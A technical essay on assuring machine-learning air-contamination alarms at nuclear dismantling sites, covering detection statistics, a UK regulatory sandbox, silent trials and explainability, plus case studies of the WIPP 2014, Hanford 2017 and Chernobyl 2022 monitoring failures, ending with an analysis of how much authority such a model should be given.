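Ten years of operation with 20 events and no recorded misses would show only that the alarm catches at least 86% of events. Even that figure would probably be too high, because a site mostly learns about the events that set off an alarm. It learns about the events the alarm misses only if something else reveals them, such as EDF's delayed filter measurements.

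Several sites could pool their records if they all used the same version of the network. Thirty sites with two events each a year would collect 299 events within five years, but the 99% figure would then be an average over all the sites. If the events were split equally among five kinds of dust, each kind would have about 60, and 60 events without a miss support a claim of only 95%. The licensees would need 1,495 events to show 99% for each kind.

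### Test aerosols, injected signals and simulation

Since real events are so rare, most of the evidence has to come from events that people create.

Test aerosols are the most realistic. On a bench such as ICARE, a test covers the pump, filter, detector and software together. The alumina experiment took a little over four hours, so at two runs a day, 299 runs would take about 150 working days. To measure misses, the laboratory would also have to add an artificial alpha emitter to the air, which is expensive and needs strict containment. A bench test can't show that dust at the site will behave like the laboratory's powder, or that it will reach the sampler.

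Testing with injected signals is quicker. A program adds the counts that plutonium would produce to the live readings of monitors on site, and the developers record whether the network responds. With one injection per monitor per day, forty monitors would complete 299 tests in eight days. The background is real, including whatever dust and radon the work produces that week, but the added signal never passes through the filter. If real plutonium arrived with coarse dust, its alpha particles would lose energy in the dust and its peak would spread out. If the program adds a clean peak, the test is therefore easier than detecting real plutonium in those conditions.

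Simulation can cover combinations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a large plutonium release during heavy scraping on a day with a lot of radon. A million simulated examples can give a very precise detection rate for the simulated world, but that precision does not account for errors in the simulation. Adelard would use simulated data to fill gaps in other data, and doubts that anyone could build much confidence in a model trained only on simulated data.

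The three methods are more useful together. Researchers can first compare simulated spectra with bench measurements and correct the simulation until the two agree. They can then inject the corrected signals into live readings. A licensee that did this could claim a detection rate for specified kinds of dust, release size and background, and each part of the claim would rest on a measurement. It would still need separate evidence that contaminated air reaches the sampler, for example from smoke tests in the room.

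### The UK sandbox of 2025–26

ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates discharges and waste in England, tried out this kind of reasoning with industry in a sandbox between September 2025 and March 2026. They had run a smaller pilot in 2022–23. The new sandbox covered supervised machine learning, in which people label the training examples, and only models that perform a single task and stop learning before use.

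For each application, the participants drew up a mock assurance case, a trial version of the structured argument that a licensee would later submit. It rested on three claims:

1. The requirements for the system are sufficiently defined.
2. The system meets them at first.
3. The system continues to meet them in the future.

For AI, Adelard suggests in its route map replacing the two legs with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence, and the sandbox shows roughly what that would look like. The third claim is the hardest to support at a dismantling site, where conditions change as the work goes on.

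There were two use cases. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C worked on the first, weld inspection. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which both run decommissioning sites, worked on the second, which covered two separate waste tasks.

| Task | What the learned step does | Target | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | Separates clear images from those with defects, then judges which defects matter | Detect 90% of the defects that matter, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the images with such defects and a sample of the cleared ones |
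| Radioactive sludge | Estimates from video how runny a falling drop is | Be right about at least two drops in every three | A qualified person decides how far to fill the container |
| Mixed solid waste | Picks out particular items by sight | Sort faster, still with no waste in the wrong category | A gamma detector checks the items picked out |

The weld target is the current industry standard. By the calculation above, the developers could demonstrate it by testing the models on 29 serious defects without missing any, a tenth of the number that the 99% target for an alarm requires. They trained and tested the models only on images that contain defects, so the test can't show how often the models would reject a sound weld, which determines how much of the radiographer's time they would save.

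The sludge target has no confidence level. If its errors were independent, a model that was correct on about 80% of single drops would get at least two out of three right in about 90% of sets. But its errors on three drops of the same sludge in front of the same camera are probably correlated. The developers had not yet collected the training data and expected to produce them on a test rig by dropping materials with known properties.

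Waste sorting is the application closest to a learned alarm. The learned step currently finds about 80% of the items. The existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma checks, has put no waste in the wrong category. The new gamma check can catch items the model selected wrongly, but if only selected items reach the detector, it can't catch those the model overlooked. The danger then depends on where the other 20% go. If they stay with the more active waste, the site pays for unnecessary storage, but if they pass as less active, the site has made the kind of mistake that the manual process avoided.

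In an air alarm, a fixed rule that checks only the readings a network has flagged would reduce false alarms but would never find readings the network should have flagged but didn't. To act as a backup, the rule has to receive every reading.

The possible savings explain the industry's interest. ONR's report estimates them at about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new reactor project, £100 million to £500 million for the sludge method and more than £400 million for sorting. No comparable estimate exists for the savings from fewer false alarms.

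ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it had only limited information about them. The choice of cases favoured this result. Paolo Picca, ONR's innovation lead, told Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that the short timetable led ONR to prioritise ideas that licensees had already explored. In all three tasks, somebody also has time to check an output before it does harm, but a worker breathing plutonium dust does not have that time.

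### Data, drift and revalidation

ONR first finds that data on faults can be scarce, because good manufacturing produces few bad welds. Plutonium releases are similarly rare where containment is good. ONR advises developers to decide at the start whether data from other applications or artificial data would be suitable. It also expects a fresh assessment whenever a licensee moves a model to a new use, because the old training data may not suit it. General lessons from the first use can speed up the second. A network that worked at Brennilis would therefore need a new assessment at Bradwell, but its developers would already know which tests to run.

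After installation, the licensee has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance. Both planned maintenance and unintended changes can cause drift, and ONR warns that either may invalidate the original evidence. ONR wants licensees to define in advance how they will judge which changes matter, but it does not ask for complete revalidation after every change.

Adelard is stricter about changes to the model itself. Any change to the training data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation of the trained model. The two positions are compatible if the licensee treats changes to the software separately from changes to the site.

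After retraining, the developers can replay the recorded spectra from all 299 bench runs through the new version in minutes, because the old measurements still show how real filters behave. But they have to keep some recordings back, or they will gradually tune the network to its own test. A new kind of dust requires new bench tests, because no recording contains it. If every new building needed another 150 working days of tests, a crew that moved once a year would spend more than half the year waiting for its alarm. A licensee would therefore do better to test many kinds of dust before the first installation.

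ONR also expects the licensee to understand what it is buying. Contractors may regard their training data as confidential, but legal responsibility stays with the licensee. ONR notes that the necessary skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector. A contract for a learned alarm should settle at the start who may see the data, who may change the model and who pays for the new tests.

### AMLAS

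The sandbox partners also studied AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It divides the assurance work into six stages, and each stage produces a piece of the final argument. For an air alarm, they might look like this:

1. **Scope:** The licensee states what the alarm does, where it will run and what else protects the crew.
2. **Requirements:** It turns this into measurable demands, for instance to detect 99% of releases of a stated size in air with up to a stated amount of dust.
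3. **Data:** The developers show that their spectra are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those demands.
4. **Learning:** They record how they chose and trained the network.
5. **Verification:** Other people test it on spectra that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment:** The licensee tests it inside the real monitor and watches its performance in use.

This order exposes gaps in the data before anyone trains a network. If the second stage includes a requirement for performance in wet concrete dust, for example, a lack of such data becomes obvious at the third stage. AMLAS does not set a pass mark, so the licensee and the regulator still have to agree on the 99% figure. ONR expects that in the near term the evidence will have to be defined for each application, in proportion to its role and risk.

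### Silent trials alongside the existing alarm

In a silent trial, the network receives the same readings as the existing alarm and records what it would have done, but it can't sound or silence any alarm, so the crew keeps its present protection. ONR's closest recommendation to this is to learn from trials and early operation, with controls that make the system fail safely. It advises strict controls at first and a design flexible enough for the licensee to relax them later if the evidence supports it.

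Silent trials quickly produce evidence about false alarms. If forty monitors run for 28 days and the network gives no false alarms, the licensee can say with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one per monitor per year under those conditions. The fixed-rule alarms in the earlier example would give about 16 in the same time. But a month of cutting pipes provides little evidence about false alarms while scraping concrete, so the trial should include every dusty job the site expects.

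The two alarms provide the most useful evidence when they disagree. If only the fixed-rule alarm sounds, the network has either avoided a false alarm or missed a release, and laboratory analysis of the filter can usually show which. If only the network responds, it may have found something that the fixed rule missed. The laboratory should also analyse a random sample of filters from periods when neither alarm sounded, because otherwise nobody would find the events that both missed.

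The licensee should fix the network and its threshold before the trial begins. If the developers adjust either during the trial, they are using it as training data and will need a new trial. Technicians should not see the network's output during the trial, because a technician who reads "dust" on a screen may skip the swab that would have shown whether the network was right.

A silent trial provides almost no evidence about misses, since a site may have no real event in a year. Blind injections can provide some of this evidence if the person who schedules them keeps the times from the developers. The trial also cannot show how people will behave once the network's output affects decisions, because until then they have no reason to trust or ignore it.

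### What an explanation proves

An international exercise in 2025 dealt more closely with the problem of a learned alarm than the British sandbox did. RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), examined an AI application that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear power plant. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants developed a mock case for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection and discussed it over two workshops. About 30 people attended the one in Toronto that October, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. Because the case was hypothetical, the exercise records what regulators and industry would want to see but does not test whether any system could provide it.

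NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises two main challenges that the project's participants identified. The first was data, which must be plentiful, high quality, well managed and representative. The second was explainability, the ability to show why a system gave a particular output. The participants wanted AI systems to provide justifications that people can quantify and audit. But they concluded that where safety depends heavily on a system, it also needs several independent layers of protection. The supporting bodies included France's ASNR and the British, American and Canadian regulators.

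People disagree about how much an explanation is worth as evidence. The designers of the French air-monitor network built a display tool to answer the "black-box" objection. Adelard is sceptical of such tools because it argues that an explanation is useful only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current methods do not achieve this. In its view, a network trained on data has no model of the physical world on which to base an explanation.

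Part of the disagreement disappears if explanations are used to find faults rather than to prove that there are none. Suppose the French tool showed that the network had raised an alarm because of counts at 9 MeV, where neither plutonium nor radon's main decay products give a peak. That display alone would be reason enough for the developers to recheck their training data. But no number of sensible displays or correct alarms would show that the network's next decision will be sound.

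The displays also need testing, because a display can look convincing without reflecting what the network did. If the tool marks the counts near 5.2 MeV as decisive, a developer can remove those counts and run the spectrum again. If the alarm score barely changes, the display was wrong. Repeating this on several hundred spectra gives an error rate for the displays, which a regulator can weigh like any other test result.

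A built-in constraint, such as the rule that more counts in the plutonium window can never lower the alarm score, is stronger evidence than a display because an independent team can prove mathematically that it holds for every possible spectrum. The constraint prevents only one kind of mistake, but it is a written requirement that the software either meets or does not, so it can be assessed in the ordinary way under both production excellence and independent checking.

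A technician who sees an explanation, such as a plausible picture of stretched radon peaks, may also accept the verdict "dust" more readily than one who sees only a number, even when the verdict is wrong. Developers could measure this by showing technicians correct and incorrect verdicts, with and without the picture, and counting how many of the incorrect ones they catch. If the picture lowers that count, the licensee would do better to leave it off the operator's screen and keep it for the engineers who investigate faults.

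## Who responds to alarms at decommissioning sites

When an alarm sounds at a dismantling site, the crew leaves, a technician looks for the cause, a manager decides whether work may restart, and the licensee either reports the event or files the alarm as false. The law determines who is responsible for these steps, while most of the details are left to site procedures. Events at an American waste repository in 2014, at the Hanford site in 2017 and at Chernobyl in 2022 each exposed a different weakness in such arrangements.

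### One alarm from horn to closed record

Suppose three workers in masks are cutting up a glove box inside a tent when the air monitor sounds. They leave by the route in their instructions and stop at the barrier, because they could carry contamination beyond it. Technicians check their skin and clothing and swab their noses. Later, a technician in protective clothing enters the tent to collect the monitor's filter.

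Silencing an alarm stops the horn but leaves the alarm on the display. Resetting it clears the alarm so that the monitor can sound again. Overriding or disabling it stops the monitor from warning anyone. The table shows who is typically allowed to do each, though each site sets its own rules.

| Step | Who acts | Who may change the alarm | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Everyone in the room; a supervisor counts them at the barrier | Nobody in the room | Time, reading, names, masks worn |
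| Checking people | Radiation protection technicians | Control-room staff may silence their own buzzer | Contamination found, time spent in the room |
| Verifying | A technician with a fresh filter, swabs and a portable sampler | The technician may silence the horn once the room is empty | Filter number, each count and its time, the spectrum |
| Deciding | The radiation protection manager | The manager authorises the reset | The cause, the evidence for it, who decided |
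| Closing | The licensee's management | A disabled monitor needs written approval and a replacement | Restart approval, any report to the regulator |

The technician should save the spectrum and remove the filter before anyone resets the monitor, since a reset may clear stored readings. If a second count of the filter indicates radon, the manager can usually reopen the room the same day. Otherwise the room stays shut until a laboratory identifies the material.

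When a crew demolishes a building in the open air, the monitors are around the edge of the work. If an alarm sounds, people take cover instead of leaving, because the safest place for everyone but the crew is usually indoors with the ventilation off.

### Legal duties in Britain, the United States and France

Britain's Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 make the employer responsible for monitoring radiation. The employer must consult a radiation protection adviser, a qualified expert, on matters such as calibrating monitors and testing warning devices. It must also write local rules for each controlled area and appoint a radiation protection supervisor to see that people follow them. The supervisor is usually close to the work, while the adviser may visit only occasionally. The employer remains legally responsible even with both in place.

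The same regulations require a qualified person to test monitoring equipment, or supervise the test, before its first use and at suitable intervals afterwards. The employer must keep the results for at least two years. It must also have a contingency plan for foreseeable accidents and analyse the cause whenever it uses the plan. On a licensed nuclear site, a licence condition also forbids operating a plant unless its safety devices are connected and in good working order. If the safety case counts an air monitor among those devices, a supervisor who disables it must also stop the work.

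The United States has two sets of radiation protection rules, both in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 20 applies to companies licensed by the NRC, such as the owners of closed power stations. Part 835 applies to Department of Energy sites, which include most of the old weapons plants. The company hired to run each of these sites has the licensee's role, but its authority comes from a contract with the department.

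Part 20 requires the licensee to carry out surveys and calibrate its instruments, but it leaves the naming of responsible staff mainly to each licence. It is more precise about reporting. The licensee must tell the NRC within 24 hours if a person present for 24 hours could have taken in more than a full year's allowance, and immediately if the intake could have been five times that. With an annual allowance of 2,000 DAC-hours:

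24-hour report: 2,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 83 DAC, sustained for a day

immediate report: 5 × 2,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 417 DAC, sustained for a day

A real release of 10 DAC that lasted an hour would empty the room but would not reach either level. The regulator might therefore learn of it only by inspecting the site's records.

Part 835 requires real-time air monitoring where people may need an immediate warning to stop breathing contaminated air. It also has a broader, general monitoring rule, which the US Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2019) applied to Hanford. This rule requires monitoring to detect changes in radiological conditions and the gradual build-up of radioactive material, and to verify that controls are containing the material, so a site can break it even if every air monitor works.

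In France, the employer appoints a radiation protection adviser, and at a nuclear installation a dedicated team of specialists fills this role. The alarm sequence that Dougniaux describes matches this division of roles. The licensee normally reports a significant event to ASNR within two working days and sends its analysis within two months.

| System | Who must ensure monitoring | Named roles | Reporting a serious release |
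|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 regulations | Employer | Adviser and supervisor | Without delay, above listed quantities |
| US, Part 20 | Licensee | Mostly left to the licence | Immediately or within 24 hours |
| US, Part 835 | The department's contractor | Set out in an approved radiation protection programme | Under separate department orders |
| France | Employer and licensee | Adviser or specialist team | Normally within two working days |

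All four systems specify who is responsible and how well the instruments must work, but not who may reset an air monitor or how soon a technician must collect the filter. A licensee can therefore comply with the law and still have no one on site at night who can verify an alarm.

### Alarm priorities and alarm load

Two IEC standards deal with the number of alarms a person has to handle. IEC 62241 covers alarms in the main control rooms of nuclear power plants, including how designers rank them, present them, and filter out those that only follow from another alarm. IEC 62682 covers the process industries, such as refineries and chemical works. The method in IEC 62682 is easy to transfer to a site whose control room is about to be demolished, although neither standard was written for one.

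The standard reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response. For every proposed alarm, a team writes down the cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. If the team cannot name a response, the signal should not be an alarm. The consequence and the available time determine the priority. Plutonium in the air of an occupied room would get a high priority because the consequence is serious and the time is short, while a weak pump on a sampler in an empty corridor would get a low one.

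IEC 62682 also distinguishes three ways of suppressing an alarm. An operator may "shelve" it for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. The system may be designed to suppress it in stated conditions, such as when a plant is shut down. Staff may also take it out of service, which needs authorisation and a record because the alarm stays off until someone restores it. If an air monitor keeps sounding because of a torn filter, staff should take its alarm out of service and use a portable monitor in its place.

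The guide values for alarm load show the limits of applying the standard to radiation alarms.

| Measure | Guide value for one operator | Forty monitors with 210 false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | About 144 alarms a day is acceptable | 0.6 a day |
| Flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | Possible if one dusty job sets off many monitors |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Nearly all high, because each one empties a room |

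The site's alarm load is far below the acceptable level, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. A refinery operator can deal with a typical alarm in a minute or two without leaving their chair. An air alarm at the site stops a crew, occupies a technician and may take hours to close. A licensee that counted only alarms per operator would not notice if people stopped believing the alarms.

### Remote monitoring and the night shift

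Networked monitors let a few people watch a large site. At West Valley, staff in a demolition control room follow all 14 air monitors around the work on one display, which refreshes every 15 seconds, according to West Valley CTF. The software subtracts a rolling ten-minute average as background. The same staff watch the demolition on live video, track wind speed and dust suppression, and manage the collection of filters from the site's 23 fixed air samplers. If a reading rises, they can see at once whether the excavator has just pulled down a wall.

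Subtracting the rolling average can hide how much a steady release has left on the filter. If the release adds 5 counts a minute to the reading every minute, the average of the last ten minutes lags about 25 counts a minute behind the current reading, and the difference stays at about 25 however long the release lasts. Staff would need to watch the unsubtracted count as well to notice the build-up.

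Remote monitoring reduces the number of people needed to watch the monitors, but someone still has to collect the filter. If each of 210 false alarms a year occupied the only technician for an hour, then about five times a year another alarm would sound while the technician was busy. The true figure would be higher because dust and weather affect several monitors at once. At night the technician may be at home, and the time to verify an alarm then depends mostly on how long it takes to reach them by phone and for them to drive to the site.

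### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), 2,150 feet (655 metres) down in a salt bed in New Mexico, takes plutonium-contaminated waste from the clean-up of American weapons sites. The US Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) describes what happened there on the night of February 14. Nobody was underground, because a fire on a salt truck nine days earlier had halted work. There were 11 people on the surface.

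| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:13 | The one working underground air monitor passes its first alarm level, 30 DAC |
| 23:14 | It passes the second level, 50 DAC, with a reading of 332 DAC, and the ventilation starts switching to filters |
| 23:42 | The control-room operator disables the monitor as faulty |
| About 00:35 | Alarms report a clogged air sampler in the exhaust and rising pressure across the filters |
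| 06:37 | The radiological control manager removes a filter from the exhaust sampler |
| 07:15 | The count shows 4.4 million alpha decays a minute |
| 09:15 | A sample from beyond the filters shows that some material has escaped |
| 09:34 | Management orders everyone on site to take shelter |

The monitor did its main job when its second alarm automatically diverted the exhaust air through high-efficiency filters. According to the investigators, filtered flow began 56 seconds later, and the filters caught an estimated 99.5% of the airborne material. Disabling the monitor half an hour later did not undo the diversion.

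The designers intended the action to be automatic, but for about ten years staff had had to open a damper on the fan by hand, because its flow sensor had begun to fail in the salty air. Workers had also closed a second airflow regulator by hand that afternoon because its remote control had been broken for about a year. The acting shift manager was near the fan only because guards had reported arcing at an electrical substation. He heard the fan start and knew what to do, although the written procedure did not cover it. The investigators' own chronology places the radio call about the damper at 23:24, which is hard to reconcile with the 56 seconds.

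Some air also leaked past two dampers that were supposed to close off the route around the filters. The filters alone should have let through about one part in 4 million. With the leak, about one part in 200 got out, or 20,000 times as much.

The monitor had reached about 208,000 DAC before the operator disabled it. An unmasked worker in that air would have used up a year's allowance of 2,000 DAC-hours in about 35 seconds. Neither the operator nor the radiological control manager, who heard about the alarm by telephone, believed the reading. The manager saw no need to call in technicians before the morning shift. Ted Wyka, who led the investigation, said that staff "failed to believe initial indications of the release", according to the Associated Press (2014).

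They had reasons for doubt, since the monitors were designed for fairly clean air and salt dust kept coating their detectors. Faulty monitors had caused seven switches to filtration in 2013 alone, and a monitor was out of action 30% of the time in 2012, according to the site's figures. Staff told the investigators that disabling a malfunctioning monitor had become standard practice. Laboratory studies of false alarms predict this loss of trust, which here occurred at a site with a real hazard.

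A second monitor at the same spot could have shown whether the alarm was real. The alarm procedure allowed for the two to verify each other "if both CAMS are in service", but the second had worked for only three days since September. If each monitor is out of action 30% of the time and their faults are independent, both are out 9% of the time, but here the same dust was causing faults in both. Even without the second monitor, the clogged sampler and the rising filter pressure were two further signs within an hour and a half. Salt could have explained each separately, but a filter count would have distinguished salt from plutonium, and the count took 38 minutes once the manager had the filter.

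No radiation protection technician was on site overnight, and the one on call did not answer. The investigators' report gives both 01:42 and 02:38 as the time when the operator notified the manager. The technicians kept no running log that might have helped establish the sequence of events. The night staff went home without a contamination check and the day shift came in between 06:00 and 07:00, before anyone had counted a filter.

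The written procedures made delay easier. One procedure covered the first alarm level but not the second. It also said that if nobody was underground, the operator should skip the immediate announcement and call the shift manager, although air from underground comes out where people work on the surface. A separate procedure for the second level called for a warning signal and a public announcement, but staff gave neither. The site had cancelled or rescheduled 18 emergency drills in the past year.

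Twenty-one workers had tested positive for small intakes by March 28. Of the 14 people with the highest potential exposure, 13 had positive faecal samples, while all of their urine samples and chest scans were below the detection level. If the site had relied on urine samples alone, it would have recorded no intakes in this group.

The monitor detected the release that night and its alarm reached the control room within a minute, but the operator and the manager misjudged the alarm. The investigators attributed the root cause to the management of the company and of the department's local office, and the maintenance history supports that finding. Waste handling had to stop unless at least one monitor at the waste face was working, so staff postponed monthly tests that a monitor might fail. The site also gave the monitors its lowest safety classification, which allowed staff to switch off the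 last one without asking a nuclear safety specialist.

Investigators first suspected a roof fall or a loose roof bolt. EPA's *2014 Radiological Event at the WIPP* explains that the cause was a chemical reaction in a drum of nitrate salts packed with an organic absorbent. Responders did not need to know the cause to respond correctly that night.

### Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant, 2017

Workers at the Plutonium Finishing Plant in Washington State once turned liquid plutonium into metal "buttons" for weapons. In November 2016 the contractor CH2M Hill began to demolish the plant in the open air. It used water sprays and a glue-like fixative to hold down the dust, and it had air monitors around the boundary.

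On the morning of June 8, 2017, one of these monitors sounded shortly after a crew removed the third section of a contaminated glove box. Fox and Gutowski (2017) report in *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending June 9, 2017* that workers stopped and took cover as planned, and technicians went out to survey. Both were resident inspectors for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body. About 350 people stayed indoors for some three hours, according to the DOE Richland Operations Office's *Statement on Take Cover At the Plutonium Finishing Plant* (2017).

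The response followed the plan, but the department later counted 31 workers with intakes from the June event. A monitor at the boundary can give a warning only once the material has reached it. An initial review could not determine the cause, according to Fox and Gutowski's report for the week ending June 16, 2017. In July the company completed a separate evaluation, which the US Department of Energy cites in its notice. The evaluation identified two apparent causes: the work instructions contained too few controls, and the water did not keep the particles inside the boundary. It also found that the airborne activity was more than ten times higher than the company's computer model had predicted, and that the contamination lay in scattered spots, not in the even layer the model had predicted.

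On Friday, December 15, after the last walls of the most contaminated section had come down, staff found contamination on a flat metal survey plate outside the controlled area and on a vehicle parked nearby. High winds on Sunday night and Monday then spread more of it across roads, car parks and offices. The monitors did not alarm during either spread, and Fox and Gutowski (2017) note in *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending December 22, 2017* that nothing had indicated high airborne levels.

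Surface contamination was far above the limits. One private car had removable alpha contamination of 8,000 decays a minute per 100 square centimetres, 400 times the threshold of 20 for a contamination area. Surveys also found contamination in a dining area, and workers drove two contaminated cars off the site before anyone had cleared them. The failure to contain the material was serious, but the doses were small. Eleven people had intakes, with doses of up to 0.13 mSv, which is under 1% of the usual annual limit.

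Particle size most likely explains the silence. Weapons Complex Monitor's *CH2M Cites Root Causes of Hanford Radioactive Contamination Spread* (2018) reports CH2M's view that heavy particles may have settled out of the air too quickly. A simple calculation supports this. A particle that behaves in air like a water droplet 10 micrometres across falls at about 3 millimetres a second and takes nearly an hour to drop ten metres. At 100 micrometres, it falls at about 25 centimetres a second and lands in about 40 seconds. In a wind of 5 metres a second, the larger particle would travel about 200 metres, which is far enough to reach a car park, but it would have little time to enter a sampler.

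Chance also matters when a few large particles carry most of the activity. If there is one such particle in every 100 cubic metres of air, a monitor that draws two cubic metres an hour has a 2% chance of catching one each hour. The average concentration across the area could be high enough to warrant an alarm while almost every monitor read zero.

Some material stayed in the air at levels the monitors could not detect. The Columbian reported that laboratory analysis of air samples taken between October and early January found plutonium and americium below the regulatory limits. Like EDF's delayed filter measurements, laboratory analysis is more sensitive than the monitors but slower, and the results came too late to affect the demolition.

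Managers had treated the monitors' silence as evidence that the dust controls worked. Confidence in the monitors influenced the speed and methods of demolition, and crews brought the building down faster than they could remove the rubble. *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending March 9, 2018* (Fox, 2018) describes the two root causes in the company's draft report as over-reliance on selected data and inadequate review of risks as conditions changed. Staff had dealt with each small spread of contamination separately and came to see such events as normal.

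The company had also made weak corrections after the earlier alarm. After June, it set a minimum width for the water-cannon spray, because a narrow jet could push contamination outwards, but by December it had dropped this requirement from its instructions. It chose a half-strength fixative after judging the mixture by eye, although the manufacturer advised against any dilution.

The US Department of Energy found that the company had broken the monitoring rule in Part 835. Routine surveys during demolition covered only fixed points, such as the metal plates, and the edges of the controlled area, so they could not reliably find scattered spots of contamination. The department had already cut the company's fees by about $2.8 million over the two events, and it did not add a fine.

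The monitors measured fine dust in the air that reached them, but most of the December hazard was coarse material falling to the ground. No evidence suggests that the monitors were broken or that their signals failed to arrive. The organisation was at fault for relying on one kind of instrument that could not detect most of the hazard. Technicians with survey meters and simple metal plates found what the monitors had missed. The company's 42 corrective actions included models that account for larger particles and training on how far to rely on air monitors. The *Outdoor Air Emission Monitoring Technical Basis Document* from CPCCo, the contractor that later took over the work, covers both airborne particles and those that move along surfaces.

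### Chernobyl, 2022

Chernobyl's last reactor closed in 2000, and the plant is being dismantled inside an exclusion zone where the soil still contains caesium from the 1986 accident. A network of gamma monitors across the zone sends its readings by radio to a central server. Russian troops seized the site on February 24, 2022. That evening and the next morning, the published readings jumped at many monitors. The reading at one monitor near the plant rose from about 3 to about 65 microsieverts an hour.

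The reading itself was not an emergency, since a person would need about 300 hours at 65 microsieverts an hour to reach 20 mSv. It mattered because damage to the spent fuel stores or to the shelter over the destroyed reactor could have begun with a similar rise. Ukraine's nuclear regulator attributed the increase to heavy vehicles stirring up contaminated soil. The IAEA, citing the regulator's figures, gave a maximum of 9.46 microsieverts an hour, about a seventh of the highest published value. It called the levels low, and the data stopped soon afterwards.

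Wood, Beresford and colleagues tested the official explanation in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (2023) and concluded that neither disturbed soil nor a leak from the plant could plausibly account for the readings. Caesium in the soil was already irradiating the detectors from the ground, and lifting a little of it into the air adds no new radioactivity. Digging can expose deeper, more radioactive soil, but the effect is limited. In April 2022 an IAEA team measured about four times the nearby dose rate where soldiers had dug trenches, whereas readings at the station near the plant had risen about twentyfold.

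Wood and colleagues suggested that something had disrupted the wireless signals between the detectors and the server, corrupting the readings. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, argued the same year that patterns in the published values pointed to deliberate manipulation of the data. Such manipulation would require someone with access to the system. The public evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and no official investigation appears to have established a cause.

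Investigators can test such readings without trusting the network:

- **Timing:** A radioactive cloud in a wind of 5 metres a second takes about 33 minutes to travel between stations 10 kilometres apart. A simultaneous jump at both suggests a fault in something they share.
- **Persistence:** Caesium dust that settles near a detector keeps the reading high for years unless rain or people remove it. A reading that returns exactly to its old value suggests that little or nothing landed.
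- **Local records:** A detector that stores its own measurements allows someone to compare them later with what the server received.
- **A second instrument:** A person with a hand-held meter can check a station directly, if it is safe to go there.

At Chernobyl, the last check was the hardest to arrange. About 200 staff worked under armed guard for nearly four weeks before the first large group could go home. The site lost its outside power supply for several days in March, and the IAEA lost the remote link to its own safeguards equipment, which tracks nuclear material. Ukraine's regulator had to rely on what the plant's managers could tell it. By June, most of the network's detectors were sending data to the IAEA again, and their readings matched those from before the invasion. These readings make a large, lasting release very unlikely, but they arrived more than three months after someone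 might have needed to act on them.

The failure most probably lay in the data link or with someone who had access to the data. Nobody has shown that the detectors were faulty. Officials also offered the soil explanation before anyone had checked it on site, and it spread widely because it sounded reasonable.

A dismantling site can lose its monitoring data through something as ordinary as a cut cable or a failed server. The horn in the room should therefore work without the network, and each monitor should keep its own record. A control-room display should mark a lost signal as a fault instead of continuing to show the last normal reading. Once the signal is lost, the licensee no longer knows whether the room is safe, so it should keep people out until someone has measured the air or the dose rate by another method.

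## The argument for letting a learned alarm replace judgement

At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an operator disabled a monitor that had detected a real release, and staff at French dismantling sites blamed radon for alarms caused by dust. Such mistakes are an argument for letting a well-tested model decide instead, but whether that is sensible depends on how much the model is allowed to do.

### Five grades of authority

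| Authority | What the model does without asking anyone | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Shows a person its verdict, such as "probably dust" | A wrong decision, if the person accepts the verdict unchecked |
| Add alarms | Sounds the horn when the fixed rule has not | A needless evacuation |
| Rank alarms | Changes the order in which people deal with alarms | A late response to a real event |
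| Silence alarms | Stops an alarm that the fixed rule has raised | A release that nobody hears about |
| Trigger action | Operates equipment, such as a valve or damper | Anything from a short delay to a discharge, depending on the action |

Actions with the same grade on Adelard's scale of autonomy can carry different risks. Silencing a horn, closing a drain valve and opening one would all count as limited control, but a model that wrongly closes the valve delays work, while one that wrongly opens it lets contaminated water leave the site. A licensee therefore also has to ask whether each action adds protection or removes it.

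A licensee can also change a model's authority during a single alarm. While the crew is in the room, the licensee might allow the model only to add alarms. Once everyone has left, the model could rank the alarm and suggest a cause.

### Adding alarms and silencing them

Suppose a fixed-rule alarm and a learned alarm monitor the same air. If either can sound the horn, an event goes unnoticed only when both miss it. But if the learned alarm can silence the fixed-rule alarm, the horn sounds only when both detect the event, so it goes unnoticed if either one misses it.

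In the earlier example, the fixed rule caught 73% of events that added 50 counts. Suppose the learned alarm catches 90% of them, and that the two miss events independently:

either can sound the horn: 1 − 0.27 × 0.10 = 97.3% caught

both must agree: 0.73 × 0.90 = 65.7% caught

Assuming independence is generous, since the same dust could mislead both the monitor and the model. Even without that assumption, a model that can only add alarms cannot bring the figure below 73%, because the existing monitor still sounds every time it would have sounded before, however bad the model is. A model that can only silence alarms cannot raise the figure above 73%.

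The drawback is more alarms. If the model gave one false alarm per monitor per year, the forty-monitor site would have 250 alarms a year instead of 210. Adelard warns that although an AI system installed alongside existing measures may fail safely, extra spurious trips can cancel its benefit.

### Silencing 189 false alarms a year

Silencing is attractive because the forty monitors give 210 false alarms and two real ones a year. The table compares two filters that each remove 90% of the false alarms.

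| Filter | False alarms left per year | Real alarms silenced | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | None | 0.9% |
| Keeps 99% of real alarms | 21 | One every 50 years | 8.6% |
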